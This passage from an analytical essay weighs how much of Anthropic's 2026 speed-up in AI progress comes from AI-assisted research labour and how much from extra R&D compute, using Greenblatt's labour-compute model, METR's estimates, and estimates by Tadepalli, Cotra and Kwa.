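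Anthropic's view moved towards METR's during 2026. In April, with Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the faster rise of its index to human research, not AI. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

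Ruling out training compute as an explanation of the acceleration doesn't rule out R&D compute, which includes compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) makes this argument in a reply, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, and estimates that AI accounts for less than half of it. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Some of the acceleration would then come from the extra compute.

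Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here means human and AI work combined. If AI triples labour while R&D compute stays the same, progress becomes 3^0.55, or 1.83, times as fast. If Anthropic also triples R&D compute, this multiplies the speed by a further 3^0.45, or 1.64, making progress three times as fast overall.

If compute has a constant price, tripling both labour and compute is the best choice in this model. The value of one more unit of compute depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so tripling labour raises that value until compute has tripled too. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%, whatever the size of the increase. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI assistance and 36% to R&D compute, leaving 20%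 unexplained.

The 44% depends on Anthropic having made the full adjustment. If R&D compute had risen by only about 40% while labour tripled, the extra compute would have sped up progress 1.16-fold, and labour would account for about 80% of the explained speed-up. Extra compute may also be expensive, because Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's reply that the marginal cost of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling before labour's share reached 80%.

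### Whether R&D compute grew faster than before

Tadepalli infers the extra R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is the weak point of the argument. Published figures don't show this extra compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but these figures include the cost of serving customers.

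In Greenblatt's model, a fourfold increase in R&D compute makes progress 1.87 times as fast, almost exactly the acceleration METR measured. But the increase in compute can't explain the acceleration by itself, because Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly during METR's comparison period, and new ideas were getting harder to find, which offset much of the benefit. Only growth above the earlier trend can explain why progress sped up. Davidson says labour growth has accelerated but compute growth hasn't.

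R&D compute could still have grown faster if Anthropic shifted compute away from customers. In the example above, R&D compute triples relative to its old trend. If Anthropic's total compute stayed on trend, the share going to R&D would have to triple, which is impossible if R&D already used more than a third. A 40% increase would be much more feasible. This limit on reallocation favours a share for AI somewhat closer to METR's estimate, at least if total spending has recently grown as steadily as Epoch AI's average suggests.

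Some evidence supports the other side. According to Barlark, Anthropic researchers described trying many more experiments at once, and one said that writing code was no longer a bottleneck but ideas and compute still were. These accounts are consistent with heavier use of R&D compute, but they don't show how fast it grew. Data on how Anthropic divided its compute between customers, training and experiments before and after October 2025 would settle most of this dispute.

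METR and Tadepalli may also be counting different things. If Anthropic bought more R&D compute only because AI had made it worth buying, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. In that case, both count as effects of AI, and the share stays at 80%. Tadepalli's 44% applies if the contributions of labour and compute are counted separately.

Whether the extra progress came from AI assistance or extra experiments doesn't change the gain in time horizons per tenfold increase in effective compute, because both work by improving algorithmic efficiency, which effective compute already includes. It does affect the gain per tenfold increase in R&D compute, which was about a factor of ten between 2018 and 2025. If AI labour supplied most of the extra progress, horizons now grow more for each tenfold increase in R&D compute, and a slowdown in compute growth would delay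 them less than the 2018–2025 ratio implies.

### How much more productive researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must speed up researchers by far more than it speeds up overall progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, efficiency must grow three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds.

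Cotra's estimate for efficiency is also a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, close to the nearly threefold speed-up needed to explain horizon growth in 2026 if the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute is constant. The match is encouraging but loose, because Cotra's figure is relative to a period that already includes the boost from RL, while the horizon calculation starts from the slower threefold growth in efficiency.

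The table uses Greenblatt's exponents to show how much more research labour each speed-up would take. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up in efficiency growth | Labour needed if R&D compute stays on trend | Labour needed if R&D compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5× | 2× |
| 2.5× | 5.3× | 2.5× |
| 3× | 7.4× | 3× |

Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight and allows for a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. Self-reports are weak evidence, though, because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them slower.

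Kwa reached a much lower figure, about 2.5, from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, now produce eight times as much code and get no help with anything else, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.83. This barely changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other, but it falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job and AI helps less with the most important code.

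A 2.5-fold increase in labour is enough to explain the speed-up Cotra describes only if R&D compute rose about as much, as Tadepalli supposes. If R&D compute stayed on its old trend, efficiency would grow about 1.7 times as fast. But Kwa's estimate covers only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026. AI help with other research tasks, and better models since then, could have raised the total well above 2.5 by October.

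AI's contribution also has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a little evidence that it is growing. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, so the gain may be smaller in research where it is harder to tell whether an idea has worked.
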